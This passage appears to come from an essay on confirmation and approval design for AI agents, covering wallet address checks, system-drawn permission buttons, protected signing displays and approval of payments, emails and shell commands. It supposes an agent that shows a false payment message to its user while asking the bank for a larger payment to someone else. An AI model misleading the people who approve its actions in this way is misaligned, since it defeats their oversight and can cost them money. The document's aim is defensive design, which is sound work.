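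It also matters which part of the address users enter. *Iterative Design of An Accessible Crypto Wallet for Blind Users* (2023) describes a wallet that asks users to retype the last four characters of the destination address. Several blind participants liked this because they could not easily notice that an address was different, although one found it hard with a screen reader. Their preference doesn't show that the feature catches attacks. It would have failed in the $70 million case even if the victim had typed the characters from the correct address, because both addresses ended in the same six characters.

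Asking for four characters at random positions would work better. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its standard prefix. If a lookalike copies ten of them and the rest match only by chance, all four requested characters would match less than 1% of the time. The check would take more effort, particularly with a screen reader, and it would not protect someone who copied the characters from the lookalike.

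The experiments used different people, materials and attacks, so comparing their error rates can't show which task is safest overall. A fair test would give people the same payments with each of the three designs, include both changed details and misleading instructions, and count how many honest payments people failed to complete.

### Buttons that grant permission

A system can skip the permission prompt if the user's ordinary action already makes the request clear. *User-Driven Access Control* (Franziska Roesner and colleagues, 2012) proposes that the operating system draw certain buttons inside apps. When a person presses a system-drawn camera button to take a photo, the press also gives the app access to the camera. The app can choose where the button goes but can't press it or change what it means.

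This makes even a perfect imitation of the camera button useless to an app, because pressing the imitation doesn't give the app access to the camera. The app could still trick someone into pressing the genuine button, so the operating system has to keep other windows from covering that button and make sure it is visible long enough. The clickjacking experiments suggest that visibility alone won't prevent every unintended press.

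Inattention also does less damage, because people press the button when they want a photo, not to dismiss an interruption. But the button doesn't control what the app does with the photo, so the app could publish a document that someone only wanted to scan.

Apple added a similar button in 2021 that gives an app one-time access to the user's location. File pickers can work the same way, giving an app access only to the file the user selects. Buttons like these suit actions whose meaning is fixed in advance. If every shell command used the same "Run" button, users would learn almost nothing from the button about what they were allowing.

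A picker could work well for some agents. The user could choose Anna from an address book that the operating system draws, and software outside the agent's control could then block messages to anyone else. If that software checked the email actually leaving the computer, it would stop a hidden copy to a stranger even if the user missed the extra address. The agent could still attach the wrong file.

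### Protected displays that sign

Several products pair a hard-to-forge display with a signature. Hardware wallets are the best-known example, though some lack the display. *SoK* (2024), a security review of cryptocurrency wallets, describes an early Ledger model that had no display, so its owner could not verify what the device was signing. The BitBox has no display either, but it sends each transaction to a phone app for confirmation.

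Google introduced Android Protected Confirmation with Android 9 in 2018. An app supplies a short message, and a protected part of the phone displays it and signs it once the user presses a physical button. Other apps can't cover the message or press the button, even if an attacker controls the main operating system.

This provides a trusted path but not trusted rendering, because the app writes the message. If an agent supplied "Pay 50 euros to A" while asking a bank to pay 5,000 to B, the phone would display and sign the false message. The bank has to check that the signed message matches the requested payment. The system also needs support from the phone's maker, so a bank can't assume that every Android customer has it.

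Secure Payment Confirmation does something similar in web browsers. The browser shows the payee, the amount and the payment card or account in its own dialog, and the customer approves with a fingerprint or another method that unlocks a signing key. The bank can then verify that the signature covers the correct payment. Chrome added support in 2021. In 2023 the World Wide Web Consortium advanced the specification to Candidate Recommendation, a late draft stage for web standards.

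A shopping website can't redraw the browser's dialog, but malicious software that controls the browser or the whole computer might be able to. Android Protected Confirmation is designed to withstand such software, while Secure Payment Confirmation covers a more common case, where the main threat is the website. Both help banks meet the rule that a payment approval must be linked to one amount and payee, but neither shows whether the payee is honest.

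### From payments to shell commands

An agent that makes payments could use most of these designs. The decisive fields in a payment are the amount and the recipient's address, and people already look at them. In a survey of 50 people by Qin and Duan, 78% said they check the amount when a wallet asks for a signature, and 71% said they check the address. Few said they look at details such as the expiration time.

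But using an agent can make those fields harder to check. Someone who pays a bill by hand has usually looked at the invoice, while someone who tells an agent to "pay this month's bills" may never have seen an account number. That person has nothing to compare with the number on a trusted display, and can't enter the correct one without looking it up. Software could help by comparing each account with those the user has paid before and requiring manual entry only for new ones.

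The results on near matches probably also apply to email addresses, web domains and software package names, where one changed letter can lead to a different recipient or program. Here too, software should do the comparison when it has a reliable reference. A mail program could warn that an address differs by one letter from Anna's usual one. This warning is much easier to understand than two long addresses side by side.

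An email with an attachment is harder to approve than a payment because a correct recipient doesn't make the attachment safe to send. The person approving it would also need to open the file or see a reliable account of where its contents came from.

A shell command such as "python3 setup.py" may contain nothing that a layperson can judge. Retyping the command would force the person to look at every character but wouldn't help them understand it. Comparing the fingerprint of setup.py with a published one would show that the file matches the published version, which is useful only if someone trustworthy has already checked that version.

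Plain-language explanations might help more, as they did with wallet requests, but software must first work out what a command will do, and Weng's prototype could not do this for most ordinary commands. A company could avoid some of this difficulty by giving the agent separate tools for actions such as deleting one named folder or sending one file. The approval screen could then show the folder's name or the file's destination, although the person would still need to know whether the folder or file contained anything important.
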